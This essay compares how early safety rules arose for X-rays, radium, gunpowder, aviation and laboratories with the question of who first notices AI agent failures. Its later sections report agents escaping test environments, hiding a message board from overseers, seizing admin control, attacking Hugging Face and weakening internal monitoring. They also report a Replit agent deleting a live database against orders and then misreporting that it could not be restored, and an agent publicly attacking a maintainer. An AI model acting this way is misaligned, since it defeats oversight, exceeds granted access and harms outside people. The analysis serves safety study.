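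The people best placed to recognise a hazard often worked for the managers who would have to pay to remove it. Power recorded his concern about the liver tests, but DuPont decided what counted as normal. Boeing employees who acted for the FAA had a similar conflict. In a 2016 company survey, 39 per cent of those who replied felt undue pressure, and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it. Cecil Drinker, an outside investigator, had more freedom, but the radium company still altered his report. Goodrich's company doctors did speak up about liver cancers among its workers, though deaths are harder to dismiss than borderline blood tests.

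### Owners who lived beside their powder mills

DuPont began in 1802 as a family business making gunpowder on the Brandywine Creek in Delaware. According to Hagley Museum and Library's *The du Ponts*, the family lived in a house on a hill overlooking the powder yard, dealt regularly with the workers, and sometimes helped the workers' families in hard times. An explosion could endanger the owners' home as well as their employees. Unlike a chemical in a worker's blood, an explosion could not be hidden from people living nearby.

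The family took many precautions. Each mill had three thick stone walls and a light fourth side facing the creek, so that an explosion would blow outwards over the water, and the mills stood well apart. In 1843 Alfred Victor du Pont said the company had never let a man work inside the mills until he had spent a considerable time on outdoor work (Hagley Museum and Library's *Powder Workers, 1820-1860*). Workers used lamps encased in glass, and their boots were held together with wooden pegs because a spark from a metal nail could ignite the powder, according to the Encyclopedia of Greater Philadelphia's *Gunpowder Industry*.

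The mills were still very dangerous. *Eleutherian Mills* counts 288 explosions and 228 deaths between 1802 and 1921, or more than two explosions a year. One explosion in 1818 killed 34 people. The other 287 killed about 0.7 people each on average, so many probably killed nobody. This suggests the walls and the distance between mills limited the damage, even though the rules did not prevent the explosions.

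It is hard to tell how much of this was due to the family's own exposure. Any owner would want to avoid losing a mill, so a fair test would compare death rates with those at similar mills whose owners lived elsewhere. Living nearby gave the family a reason to look for the cause of an accident, but it didn't make the cause easier to find. Dave Tabler's account of an 1847 explosion quotes a remark that the cause is seldom known because such accidents usually leave no witness. One suspected cause was a nail in the heel of a workman's shoe.

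Sharing the danger probably made the works somewhat safer, but the du Pont family did not take the same care with everyone its powder could hurt. According to Hagley Museum and Library's *The Dangers of Transporting Powder*, DuPont at first moved powder secretly to evade Philadelphia's rule that gunpowder arriving in the city go into a public store. American Heritage reports that several wagonloads blew up in the centre of Wilmington before the city banned shipments through populated areas.

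## Which safety institutions did injured practitioners found, and whom did they protect?

Radiologists ran their own departments and could write their own rules, whereas asbestos workers and dial painters depended on employers to act on evidence of harm. In 1921 William Ironside Bruce, a radiologist at Charing Cross Hospital in London, died of aplastic anaemia. His obituary demanded steps, "and those not feeble and indefinite", to prevent further loss of life among X-ray workers. British specialists formed the X-ray and Radium Protection Committee that year. AuntMinnieEurope's *Ironside Bruce and the sacrifices made by the early x-ray martyrs* (2021) attributes the committee's formation to the shock of his death.

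Other growing pressures included the new Coolidge tube, the radium trade and the experience of the First World War, according to a historical presentation from the NRC, the US nuclear regulator. The 1921 recommendations built on guidance from 1915, which told operators not to test a tube's hardness with a hand. Albers-Schönberg had given the same warning in 1903.

The British committee dealt with radiation, shocks from exposed cables and the toxic gases that high voltage produces in air. In 1928 an international congress of radiologists in Stockholm set up the committee that became the International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP). Lauriston Taylor, a 26-year-old physicist from the US National Bureau of Standards, was a founding member and also organised an American committee. *Lauriston Taylor* (Dimitrokali and Rentetzi, 2025) describes the international body as barely active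 before the Second World War. It met every three years, alongside the radiologists' congresses.

### The tolerance dose

The first radiation exposure limit, proposed in 1902, was about 0.1 gray a day, the smallest amount that visibly fogged a photographic plate. It was based on what people could detect and had no connection to what the body could tolerate.

Arthur Mutscheller, a physicist, proposed a better-founded limit at a meeting of American radiologists in 1924 and published it in 1925. He called it a *tolerance dose*, an amount a person could receive indefinitely without harm. He measured it in *erythema doses*, one of which is the amount of radiation that reddens the skin. For one common kind of therapeutic X-ray, this is about 6 gray, or 20 minutes in a beam delivering 0.3 gray a minute. Early operators had also used skin reddening to calibrate their tubes, by putting a hand in the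 beam.

Mutscheller studied doctors and technicians who worked in shielded rooms. He estimated their exposure from the tube's current and voltage, the filter, their distance from the tube and the time they spent there. It came to about a tenth of an erythema dose a month. None of them showed any sign of injury, and he divided the figure by ten for safety:

limit = 1/10 erythema dose a month ÷ 10 = 1/100 erythema dose a month ≈ 0.06 gray a month

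That is about 0.72 gray a year. The Swedish physicist Rolf Sievert arrived at a tenth of an erythema dose a year, or 0.6 gray. Both men reasoned in much the same way, so the agreement between their figures is less reassuring than it looks.

Mutscheller's method was weak because it relied on nobody having been visibly hurt so far. If he had observed 30 people and found no injuries, that would, by the rule of three, have been consistent with a risk as high as one in ten. Leukaemia can take up to 25 years to appear after exposure and solid tumours generally take 25 to 40, but nobody in 1924 had spent that long in a modern shielded room.

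By 1931, radiation specialists had adopted the tolerance dose as an upper limit for workers, according to the National Academies. The American committee set its first formal limit in 1934, at about 0.3 gray a year. In 1990 the ICRP recommended an average limit of 0.02 gray a year for X-rays, one thirty-sixth of Mutscheller's figure.

The committees were formed too late to explain most of the fall in deaths among X-ray workers. Kemerink and colleagues estimate that the risk to Americans entering the work had already dropped steeply by 1903, before any of these committees existed. Better equipment and operators' own caution probably did more to reduce deaths at first. The committees' main achievement was to turn that caution into a common standard with a numerical limit.

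### Patients and the public

Until 1950 the ICRP's recommendations mainly protected the medical profession, according to *Radiation Standards Setting Organizations and Their Roles*. Some protection manuals of the early 1930s did explain how to avoid irradiating patients by accident.

Meanwhile, from the 1920s, shoe shops in North America and Europe installed fluoroscopes that X-rayed customers' feet, including children's, to check the fit. The United States alone had more than 10,000. A customer could receive as much as 1.16 gray, more than Mutscheller's limit would have allowed an X-ray worker in a year, although that limit was meant for the whole body. In the 1950s the machines carried a warning to use them no more than three times a day and 12 times a year. They had largely disappeared from American shops by 1960, but West Germany did not ban them until 1976.

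The American committee recommended an annual limit for the public in 1958, 37 years after the British committee first met. The limit was 0.005 gray of X-rays, a tenth of the usual limit for workers. Fear that radiation from the atomic bombs had caused inherited damage prompted the public limits of the 1950s. That fear was based on an early analysis of the survivors' children that later proved wrong.

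From the late 1960s critics accused both the American committee and the ICRP of favouring the nuclear industry. Members often served on several related bodies at once, and Taylor chaired the American committee for almost half a century. Dimitrokali and Rentetzi write that he answered his critics by appealing to his colleagues' integrity. But Taylor (1980) conceded that it is usually "the needs of practice that dictate the setting of standards", and that every standard is a compromise. Radiologists who set a limit in the 1920s had to work under it themselves, which gave them a reason to be careful. That safeguard was weaker once the limits also applied to reactor workers and people living near a plant.

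### The radium limit of 1941

The US Public Health Service investigated scientists' exposure to radium well before it investigated that of dial painters. In January 1922 it began an 18-month study of the 12 people in the radium section of the National Bureau of Standards, who measured nearly all the radium sold in the country. The investigators fixed dental X-ray film to the workers' bodies, found that their foreheads were receiving large doses and immediately introduced protective measures. Amelia Maggia, a dial painter, died that year. The Service did not begin a comparable study of dial painters until June 1929, and it published the results in 1933.

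*The National Bureau of Standards and the Radium Dial Painters* argues that the death of Edwin Leman, the company's chemist, in June 1925 brought focused attention to radium poisoning. Harrison Martland, the medical examiner, found radium in Leman's organs, and von Sochocky, the inventor of the paint, then suggested examining the painters. Martland's interest began before Leman's death, since he had been taking samples from the painter Grace Fryer since late 1924. He had told her only that the tests were experimental, and she did not learn the result until July 1925.

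According to Washington State University (2016), the US Department of Labor banned pointing brushes with the lips in 1929. A few years earlier the department had lacked the power to stop a harmful process, so the ban may have been only advice. Most painters had given up the practice by about 1927, but the 1933 results showed that one painter who had started after that date had 3.5 micrograms of radium in her body.

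Nobody set an exposure limit for dial painters until the military needed more luminous dials. The preface to the National Bureau of Standards' *Safe Handling of Radioactive Luminous Compound* (1941) says that dial-painting plants were expanding and hiring many new workers, and that organisations concerned with the industry had asked for guidance. Its nine-man committee included Martland, the physicist Robley Evans, Frederick Flinn, and representatives of the Navy, the Labor Department and two radium companies, but no dial painters. Flinn had examined five painters for U.S. Radium during their 1928 lawsuit and found no radioactivity in them, although later tests found it in all five.

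The committee relied largely on 27 people whom doctors had observed for about a decade and whose radium Evans and others had measured. Harm seemed to require at least 1 microgram in the body, so the members divided by ten and set the limit at 0.1 microgram. Amelia Maggia's body, which doctors exhumed in 1927, had contained 48.4 micrograms, 484 times the limit. The members also agreed that they would be comfortable if their own wives and daughters carried 0.1 microgram, but they left this test out of the published handbook.

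Supervisors could check painters against the limit of 0.1 microgram of radium without harming them. Radium in the bones gives off radon, a radioactive gas that the body breathes out, so the concentration of radon in a painter's breath showed how much radium the body held. The handbook required employers to test painters regularly and to explain all the known dangers to new workers. Anyone who reached the limit had to change jobs at once. The limit protected people who joined the trade later, but it came too late for Maggia and her colleagues, because radium stays in the bones almost indefinitely.

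### From dial painters to plutonium

In 1944 the American atomic bomb project was about to expose workers to plutonium, a metal that hardly anyone had handled. Like radium, it settles in bone and gives off alpha particles, which damage the cells around it. Glenn Seaborg, who had led the team that discovered it, recognised the similarity and wanted to avoid another disaster like the radium dial painters'.

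Scientists first calculated how much plutonium would release energy in the body at the same rate as 0.1 microgram of radium. Plutonium decays much more slowly, so the answer was 5 micrograms. Animal experiments then showed that energy was a poor guide, because plutonium did more damage than radium for the same amount of radioactivity and settled differently in the bones. In 1945 the Manhattan Project cut the limit to about 1 microgram, and the Hanford plant in Washington State, which made the plutonium, halved that. Workers who had processed plutonium at Los Alamos had an estimated 0.1 to 1.2 micrograms in their bodies, based on urine tests, so the highest were slightly over the 1945 limit.

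After the war, researchers used experiments on dogs to refine the comparison:

plutonium's toxicity in people = radium's toxicity in people × (plutonium's toxicity in dogs ÷ radium's toxicity in dogs)

This assumes the ratio is the same in both species. The figure for people came from the dial painters and others who had taken in radium. According to Washington State University, researchers estimated that there were 6,000 such people and measured 2,500 of them, some after death. The painters' illnesses were therefore most useful to a different industry, whose workers got a limit before most of them were exposed.

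### Test pilots

Test pilots founded the Society of Experimental Test Pilots in California in 1955, seven years after the many deaths at Edwards in 1948. Members tell one another about their test programmes, including what went wrong, so a pilot can learn from an accident at a rival company. The society has no authority over manufacturers, and its members can share only the lessons that someone has understood. Gulfstream's staff misunderstood both of the G650's early rolls, so they could not have warned others correctly before the fatal flight in 2011. After the crash, the NTSB asked the Flight Test Safety Committee, which the society had helped to set up, to work with the FAA on safety guidelines for test programmes.

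Passengers gained legal protection without having to wait for the pilots' society. Thomas Selfridge, an American army officer, was the first person to die in a powered aeroplane, while flying as Orville Wright's passenger in 1908. A federal law of 1926 introduced pilot licences and aircraft safety certificates. Aviation businesses had lobbied for it because they doubted that people would buy tickets if aeroplanes kept crashing.

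### Laboratories and Asilomar

Arnold Wedum, the doctor who directed safety at Fort Detrick, had good evidence of the danger because Army staff there kept catching diseases. In April 1955, 14 people from the Army's three biological warfare sites met at Detrick to compare safety problems. At first the Army limited the meetings to people with security clearance, but it added unclassified sessions in 1957, and universities, hospitals and private companies joined in the 1960s. Wedum and his colleagues published some of their results openly, including the 1956 tests of routine laboratory tasks, but civilian technicians waited about a decade to attend the meetings.

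In 1974 the CDC sorted microbes into four classes by hazard and assigned stricter containment to the more hazardous classes. In 1984 the CDC and the US National Institutes of Health published a later version that set out four biosafety levels. Level 1 allows work with harmless microbes on an open bench. Level 4, for viruses such as Ebola, requires a sealed cabinet or a full-body suit with its own air supply.

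Containment protects neighbours as well as staff only if someone designs it to. For example, a cabinet that draws air away from a technician's face must also filter that air before releasing it. In Birmingham in 1978, vaccination protected the smallpox researchers, but Janet Parker, who worked upstairs, caught the disease and died.

Biologists wrote rules for gene splicing before it had injured anyone. In the early 1970s they learned to join DNA from different species, and some feared that a bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus might infect people. In 1974 a group led by Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, asked colleagues worldwide to put off certain experiments. About 140 people met at Asilomar, in California, in February 1975 and agreed to match containment to the estimated risk, partly by using weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. The National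 Institutes of Health issued guidelines based on this approach in 1976 and relaxed them over the following years as no harm appeared.

The Asilomar conference shows that people can found a safety institution before anyone is hurt, but its circumstances were unusual. Few laboratories could do recombinant DNA research, and most of them depended on the same public funders. The scientists also had reason to fear that politicians would impose harsher rules if they did nothing. Most participants were scientists, and the public had almost no say. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held its own hearings and temporarily halted some of the research at Harvard and MIT. Nobody can show that the precautions prevented an accident, since the experiments may have been safe all along.

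### How long each group waited

Laws on medicines followed deaths among consumers, sometimes very quickly. In 1937 an American company sold an antibacterial drug dissolved in diethylene glycol, a poisonous solvent, without testing whether the mixture was safe. More than 100 people died. The government could seize the drug only because its label said "elixir", which implied that it contained alcohol. The following year Congress required manufacturers to show that new drugs were safe before selling them. In 1962, a year after doctors identified thalidomide as a cause of birth defects, Congress also required proof that drugs worked, although the problem with thalidomide had been its safety.

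| Hazard | First injury counted | First rule counted | Wait | Protection for people outside the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays | Operators, 1896 | Guidance, 1915 | 19 years | Public limit, 1958 |
| Radium paint | Dial painter's death, 1922 | Limit in the body, 1941 | 19 years | US doctors' association withdrew approval of radium medicines, 1932 |
| Laboratory infections | Typhoid, about 1885 | Hazard classes, 1974 | 89 years | Same rules, in part |
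| Powered flight (US) | Army officer, 1908 | Federal law, 1926 | 18 years | Same law |
| Gene splicing (US) | None known | Guidelines, 1976 | None | Same guidelines |
| Untested medicines (US) | Patients, 1937 | Federal law, 1938 | 1 year | Same law |

These waits depend on which rule counts as the first. X-ray workers waited seven years if Albers-Schönberg's 1903 rules count, and dial painters also waited seven years if the 1929 ban counts. The medicine law came quickly partly because its victims died within weeks of taking one named product, while most radiation deaths came years after exposure.

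How quickly the harm appeared doesn't explain why the Public Health Service studied a dozen government scientists seven years before it studied the painters, or why radium tonics stayed respectable for so long. The American Medical Association approved radium for internal use in 1914 and withdrew approval only in 1932, seven years after Martland published his findings on the painters. Eben Byers, a wealthy industrialist who had drunk large quantities of a radium tonic, died of radium poisoning in 1932, and his death was widely reported.

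Practitioners founded effective safety bodies where they had professional standing and controlled their own work, as radiologists and test pilots largely did. The boys who climbed English chimneys had neither. Pott described cancer among sweeps in 1775, and Parliament set a minimum age of eight for apprentices in 1788, but employers widely ignored that law and the ones that followed. Parliament did not pass an effectively enforced law until 1875, after decades of campaigning by reformers outside the trade.

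## Do AI companies meet agent failures first?

Radiologists had no agreed unit of exposure until 1928, and AI companies don't yet have one for agents. Anthropic counts how many agents are working at once, while OpenAI counts how long they run, so the two companies' figures can't be compared directly. By either measure, their staff work with far more agents than most customers do. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, mostly run one or two at a time, according to *Measuring AI Agent Concurrency*, an analysis of usage data by the software vendor jellyfishresearch.

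### How heavily the companies use their own agents

Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that in August 2026 about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. The agents made more than a billion decisions that month. Anthropic estimated that its model Claude "led" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Claude was counted as leading when it completed most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised.

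OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in mid-August the company's research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour agent-workdays for every workday of human labour, up from less than one before June. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports that by November use was 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per calendar day, 11 times the level in May.

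A figure of 5.7 per calendar day would be about 8 per working day in a five-day week, but *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, gives the same 5.7 as a ratio to human workdays. Either way, a typical researcher's agents now work far longer hours than the researcher does.

Some staff are much more exposed than others. In August the median OpenAI researcher used more than $600 of computing a day at the prices customers pay, while the top tenth used more than $7,000. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) reports that in June the heaviest 1 per cent of the company's daily users ran more than 60 agent-hours a day. OpenAI's lawyers and recruiters also do most of their AI work through Codex, its coding agent, so programmers are no longer the only employees who would notice agent failures.

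The companies produced all these figures themselves. OpenAI calls its measurements preliminary and says they cover most, but not all, of its agent use. Anthropic's figure of 30,000 agents covers one platform. Outsiders have had little success checking such claims. Pistillo and colleagues write that most of the decisive evidence was redacted in the most extensive independent assessment so far, which the research organisation METR carried out at Anthropic.

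Staff also use new models before anyone else can. Anthropic's staff, for example, used Claude Mythos Preview for six weeks first. OpenAI gave outside testers three weeks with GPT-5, according to Delaney and colleagues, though its own staff may have had the model for longer. If 30,000 agents ran a new model around the clock for six weeks, they would work about 30 million hours before any customer used it. If only a tenth of them ran it, the total would still be 3 million hours.

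By the rule of three, 3 million hours without a particular failure would suggest that it happens no more than once in a million hours. But if customers later ran the model for 10 million hours a week, a failure at that rate would still happen about ten times a week.

Companies can reduce this early exposure when they see a danger. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI restricted its Astra model to more secure systems because the model might have critical hacking abilities. Over the following week, the computing power used for training and experiments on models of Astra's class fell by a further 59 per cent. Increased use of other models offset about 85 per cent of that drop. OpenAI's researchers were therefore less exposed to the riskiest model, but they did almost as much training and experimentation as before.

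### How often a rare failure appears

If 30,000 agents run all day, they work for 720,000 hours. A failure that occurs once in a million agent-hours will then appear about every day and a half:

1,000,000 ÷ (30,000 × 24) ≈ 1.4 days

A firm with 30 agents running all day would wait a thousand times as long to see the failure, or about four years. It would have roughly a 23 per cent chance of seeing it in any one year.

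| How often the failure occurs | 30,000 agents, all day | 30 agents, all day | One person with two agents, 40 hours a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once in 1,000 agent-hours | 720 a day | Every 1.4 days | Every 3 months |
| Once in 1 million agent-hours | Every 1.4 days | Every 4 years | Every 240 years |
| Once in 100 million agent-hours | Every 5 months | Every 380 years | Every 24,000 years |

Only the most common failures in the table would be familiar to everyone, and Anthropic has published a rate in roughly that range. Its automatic monitor checks every action before an agent carries it out, and in August it blocked about one decision in 47,000. Agents made more than a billion decisions that month, so the monitor blocked at least 21,000 actions, or about one for every 1,000 agent-hours. Some of those actions were probably harmless, so this is not a count of failures. If agents elsewhere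 behaved the same way under the same monitor, a firm with 30 of them would also see a blocked action every day or two.

The calculation assumes that agents work continuously, which they may not. Pistillo and colleagues quote Anthropic's finding that Claude sessions spend about 80 per cent of their time waiting for a person to respond. If that is true of the 30,000 agents, they work only 144,000 hours a day, and the one-in-a-million failure appears about once a week. The small firm would wait 19 years to see it.

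OpenAI's researchers each account for about 46 agent-hours a day. By OpenAI's measure, an organisation with 1,000 such researchers, a number chosen only for illustration, would see the same failure about every three weeks. This is much less often than at Anthropic, but part of the gap exists because the companies count different things.

The calculation also assumes that every hour carries the same risk. An agent that can delete a live database is more dangerous per hour than one that can only read documents. Failures could also come in bursts, because a thousand copies of one agent can make the same mistake at the same moment.

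### All the customers together

One small firm will hardly ever see a rare failure, but there are many small firms. A thousand of them with 30 agents each would together have 30,000 agents, as many as Anthropic has, and the one-in-a-million failure would occur among them just as often.

Customers' total use may be as large as the company's own. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude Code was making 2.6 million public contributions a week to GitHub, the main site where programmers share code. If each took an agent half an hour, which is a guess, that would be 1.3 million agent-hours a week. Anthropic's 30,000 agents would do 5 million hours a week if they worked continuously, and about 1 million if they spent 80 per cent of their time waiting. The customers' figure leaves out private code and non-programming work, so the true total could be much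 larger.

AI companies' main advantage is therefore that their cases are concentrated in one place. When the failure recurs at Anthropic after a day and a half, the same people can look at both cases in the same records. Among customers, the second case happens to someone with no connection to the first, so each customer may reasonably treat it as a one-off, just as no single laboratory could see the pattern in the American *Salmonella* outbreak of 2010 and 2011.

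Concentration helps less if people stop looking. From August to December 2025, the average number of times Anthropic's staff stepped in during a Claude Code session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Staff had good reason to interrupt less, but doing so also gave them fewer chances to notice odd behavior.

### Where the known failures first appeared

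Some of the best-known agent failures began in company safety tests and reached other people's systems. In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic disclosed three incidents in its hacking tests that month, and Meta has also said that its agents compromised outside systems during testing.

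In a hacking test, an agent tries to break into a practice target. A test pilot who pushes an aircraft too far is aboard it, but if an agent leaves its test environment, the first person affected may be someone who runs another company's computers and has never heard of the test.

Other failures have appeared in ordinary work inside the companies. OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that agents doing routine coding jobs had weakened its internal monitoring, though it did not consider these cases among its most severe, according to The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. Much more often, an agent doesn't finish the job. Infobae reports OpenAI's estimate that in October agents succeeded at 46 per cent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and at 35 per cent of those that would take four to eight. They succeeded at 79 per cent of jobs that involved watching a training run, but only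 25 per cent of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. OpenAI's researchers meet such failures all the time, most of which do no harm beyond the wasted effort.

Customers have experienced more damaging failures. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an application with an agent from Replit, a company that lets people create software by describing what they want. Although he had told the agent to change nothing without permission, it deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives, and then wrongly told him he could not restore it. Lemkin recovered the data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and said the company would separate development databases from live ones.

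Replit's own staff could easily have seen an agent delete a database before this. On a test database, the deletion would have done little harm and might have looked like an ordinary bug. Lemkin's case was serious because his records were real. Replit had built its agent on other companies' models, so he was two steps removed from the developers of the underlying model. A model developer could run tens of thousands of agents on its own work and still learn of this failure from the news.

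Bystanders can also encounter agent failures. In February 2026 Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the widely used charting tool Matplotlib, rejected code that an agent had submitted. The agent then published a post attacking him. Shambaugh was an outsider, as were children exposed to leaded petrol.

An AI company's staff were unlikely to meet that failure first, because it required an agent that could publish under its own name and a stranger who was free to refuse its work. Inside a company, the person who rejects an agent's code is a colleague of whoever started the agent, and the agent usually has nowhere to publish a complaint.

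Differences of this kind may grow as more customers come from outside software development. OpenAI reports that between August 2025 and early June 2026 the number of Codex users who were not software developers rose 137-fold among individual customers and 189-fold in organisations. Inside OpenAI it rose 12-fold, probably because the company started from a higher base. These multiples don't show how large each group is. But a person who cannot read code is less likely to see that an agent is about to do something destructive, and OpenAI's lawyers, unlike most customers, can ask the engineers who built it.

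### Earliest, most frequent or most severe

People who say AI companies meet agent failures first may mean that the companies see the first case of each kind of failure, the most cases, or the worst cases.

If a failure depends on abilities that only the newest models have, the first case should almost always occur inside an AI company, because nobody else has the model. This is the best reason to expect early warnings from AI companies, but it doesn't apply to failures that older or weaker models can also produce. The Replit database deletion became public a year before the attack on Hugging Face, and the Shambaugh case came five months before it.

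Some security specialists think that even the escapes from tests were not new. At the Black Hat security conference in August 2026, Snehal Antani, co-founder of the security firm Horizon3.ai, said that his team had seen similar breakouts in 2019. Axios' *AI agents have a history of escaping tests* reports that his co-founder, Anthony Pillitiere, was running a prototype on his home network when it escaped and began scanning other systems. Evan Peña of Armadin, another security start-up, described an agent that tried to break out of the machine hosting a hacking exercise.

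Both men sell defences against this kind of attack, and they gain if customers believe they understood the problem before the large AI companies did. The 2019 case rests on the founders' recollection. If it happened as they describe, a small firm met this kind of failure years before the companies that now dominate the field, and its experience did not prevent their accidents. The case would not show that producers learn of failures late, because Pillitiere was himself a producer testing his own prototype. The 2019 agent also predated the language models that run today's agents, and scanning a neighbour's network is less serious than breaking into a company.

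Because they use agents more often, AI companies are more likely than another individual firm to meet a failure first. Their staff may not be more likely to do so than all their customers together, since the customers' total hours of use could be larger.

Pistillo and colleagues make the boldest claim, that the first series of real "bounded Loss of Control" incidents occurred in 2026, all originating in companies' internal use of AI. They define these as events that could significantly affect national security and cause great damage or suffering, but that people can still contain, perhaps at great cost.

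They cite 11 documents in support. Judging by the titles, six concern OpenAI's agents, two Anthropic's, one Google's and one Meta's. The last has no company in its title and is about hacking attempts that the research organisation Transluce found on a website. Two of the OpenAI documents describe the same attack on Hugging Face. The other OpenAI documents include reports that the company's agents interfered with American and Australian government websites and used a German wiki as a message board.

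The claim is well supported if it means that the known cases of agents breaking into outside systems on their own began with AI companies. It is less clear whether all of them were as serious as the definition requires. Taking over a wiki page is hard to call a threat to national security, although it could be an early sign of more serious incidents.

The definition also affects the result. It covers only agents that escape human control, and AI companies run the largest groups of agents and many of the tests in which agents practise hacking. A customer's lost database would not count, however serious the loss. A list of the year's most damaging agent failures, if anyone could compile one, might look quite different.

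An incident that begins inside an AI company can also harm people outside it. The attack on Hugging Face originated in OpenAI's internal use of its own agents, but Hugging Face had to deal with the intrusion and was among the first harmed. Early X-ray workers, by contrast, were usually harmed by the equipment they themselves used.

### What gets reported

The public record could overstate AI companies' share of failures. These companies keep detailed logs, employ people to study unusual behaviour and attract reporters when something goes wrong. In September 2026 OpenAI said it would regularly publish reports on unexpected or unauthorised behaviour by its models, and released six at once, according to CNA's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. A small business owner whose agent damages the business's accounts may instead blame an employee, restore a backup and never mention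 it. Lemkin described his experience to a large online audience as it happened, which most customers would not do.

The same openness can distort comparisons between companies, because a company that published nothing would appear to have no failures. OpenAI accounts for six of the 11 documents that Pistillo and colleagues cite, which could mean that its agents fail more often, that it discloses more, or that journalists scrutinize it more.

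But the record could also understate the companies' share. Pistillo and colleagues describe disclosure about internal agents as voluntary and sporadic, and say each company chooses its own measures. Fortune reported in September that OpenAI had not disclosed its agents' takeover of the German wiki page, and an incident that touches no outside system is much easier to keep private. OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public in autumn 2026, so they had commercial reasons for caution. They also had reasons to publish, because both were asking governments to trust them. Anthropic wrote that "the public needs more information", as Ghaffary reported in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*.

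Nobody can tell whether the two biases cancel out, because nobody knows the size of either. Suppose the public record contains ten failures inside AI companies and two among customers. If the companies disclose half of their failures and one customer failure in 1,000 becomes public, the true numbers are 20 and 2,000. If the companies disclose one in 100 and one customer failure in ten becomes public, the true numbers are 1,000 and 20. These rates are invented, but they show that the same record could result whether most failures happen inside AI companies or among their customers.

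Rates per hour of use would be much better evidence than a list of incidents. Anthropic's figure of one blocked decision in 47,000 is a start because it includes both the cases and the amount of activity that produced them. A matching figure for customers' agents would allow a fair comparison if the same monitor checked both groups and the agents did similar work. Even then, a monitor that checks actions one at a time would probably not have flagged an agent for posting an article about a man in another country.

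## Who noticed when AI agents failed?

Unlike early X-ray tubes, a failing AI agent does not injure the people who run it, but it leaves a *transcript* that someone has to read. The transcript logs the agent's actions and usually the reasoning it wrote out along the way.

The table lists incidents in the order they happened. The first involved a chatbot, not an agent, but it shows what can happen when testers have doubts before a release.

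| Incident | When it happened | Who noticed first | Detection lag | How it came out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's over-flattering GPT-4o update | 25 April 2025 | Some testers, before release | About 2 days after release | Users complained, and OpenAI withdrew it |
| Intrusion during an Anthropic hacking test | January 2026 | Anthropic, in old transcripts | About 7 months | Anthropic, 9 September |
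| Three more intrusions during Anthropic tests | From April 2026 | Anthropic, in old transcripts | 3 to 4 months for the earliest | Anthropic, 30 July |
| Incident in Google's Gemini tests | May 2026 | Unclear | Up to 4 months | Press report, which Google confirmed in September |
| OpenAI's agents and Australia's Medicare portal | June 2026 | Not the Australian government | About 3 months for the government | Government learned of it in September |
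| OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face | 11 to 13 July 2026 | Hugging Face | Days for Hugging Face, 9 days for OpenAI | Hugging Face, 16 July; OpenAI, 21 July |

### Hugging Face

OpenAI's staff saw the first signs of trouble about six weeks before the attack. OpenAI traces the trouble to 12 May, when an agent in a training run could not find a file it needed. The agent left a note for other agents in a store of software packages that OpenAI ran for its research systems. Others found the note and added their own, and the store became an unauthorised message board. By 26 May some agents had also reached the internet, which OpenAI had meant to prevent. At about that time, one of the company's teams noticed both the message board and the internet access.

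On 27 June a security monitoring tool flagged suspicious scanning inside the research network. Responders traced it to a hacking test called ExploitGym and saw that the agents were using the package store to exchange messages. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test.

The agents' traffic crashed the package store on 4 July. The next day, responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of it. The responders shut the store down, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the route the agents had found. The hacking tests resumed on 7 July, and by 8 July agents were back on the internet.

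OpenAI's staff fixed the immediate fault without understanding the larger problem. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders who handled the 5 July alert did not realise that the message board existed or how much the agents' exchanges mattered. Gulfstream's team had similarly resumed flying the G650 after each of its two early rolls.

The break-in began on Saturday 11 July. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits the company's own detection system, which uses a language model to separate signs of attack from routine noise, with noticing it. The company then had AI agents go through more than 17,000 recorded events to reconstruct what had happened. Commercial AI models refused because the material contained real attack commands, so staff used an openly available model on their own machines. On 16 July Hugging Face announced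 that an autonomous agent system had attacked it and that it did not know which model the system used. It had also reported the attack to the police.

Hugging Face wrote that the attackers moved through its systems "over a weekend" and that it had since improved its alerts so that a serious signal reaches someone within minutes on any day of the week. This suggests that the weekend slowed its response. *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* (Tom's Hardware), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it.

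On 17 July OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected its data. Two days later a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity in its own research systems, which agents had by then also attacked. OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and on 20 July they asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because the attacker had used them. Willison (2026), a software developer who reconstructed the timeline from a talk by OpenAI, points out that OpenAI learned of its own part in the attack through this request.

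Each company therefore noticed when agents attacked its own systems. OpenAI writes that the agents' attack on its infrastructure did not contribute to the Hugging Face break-in, and that this separate activity set off the investigation. If the agents had left OpenAI's systems alone, the company might have recognised its role even later. In July, The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* expressed doubt that OpenAI would have identified the attack without Hugging Face's analysis. OpenAI's later account partly answers this, since its own alert came independently, but connecting that activity to the break-in still depended on Hugging Face's findings.

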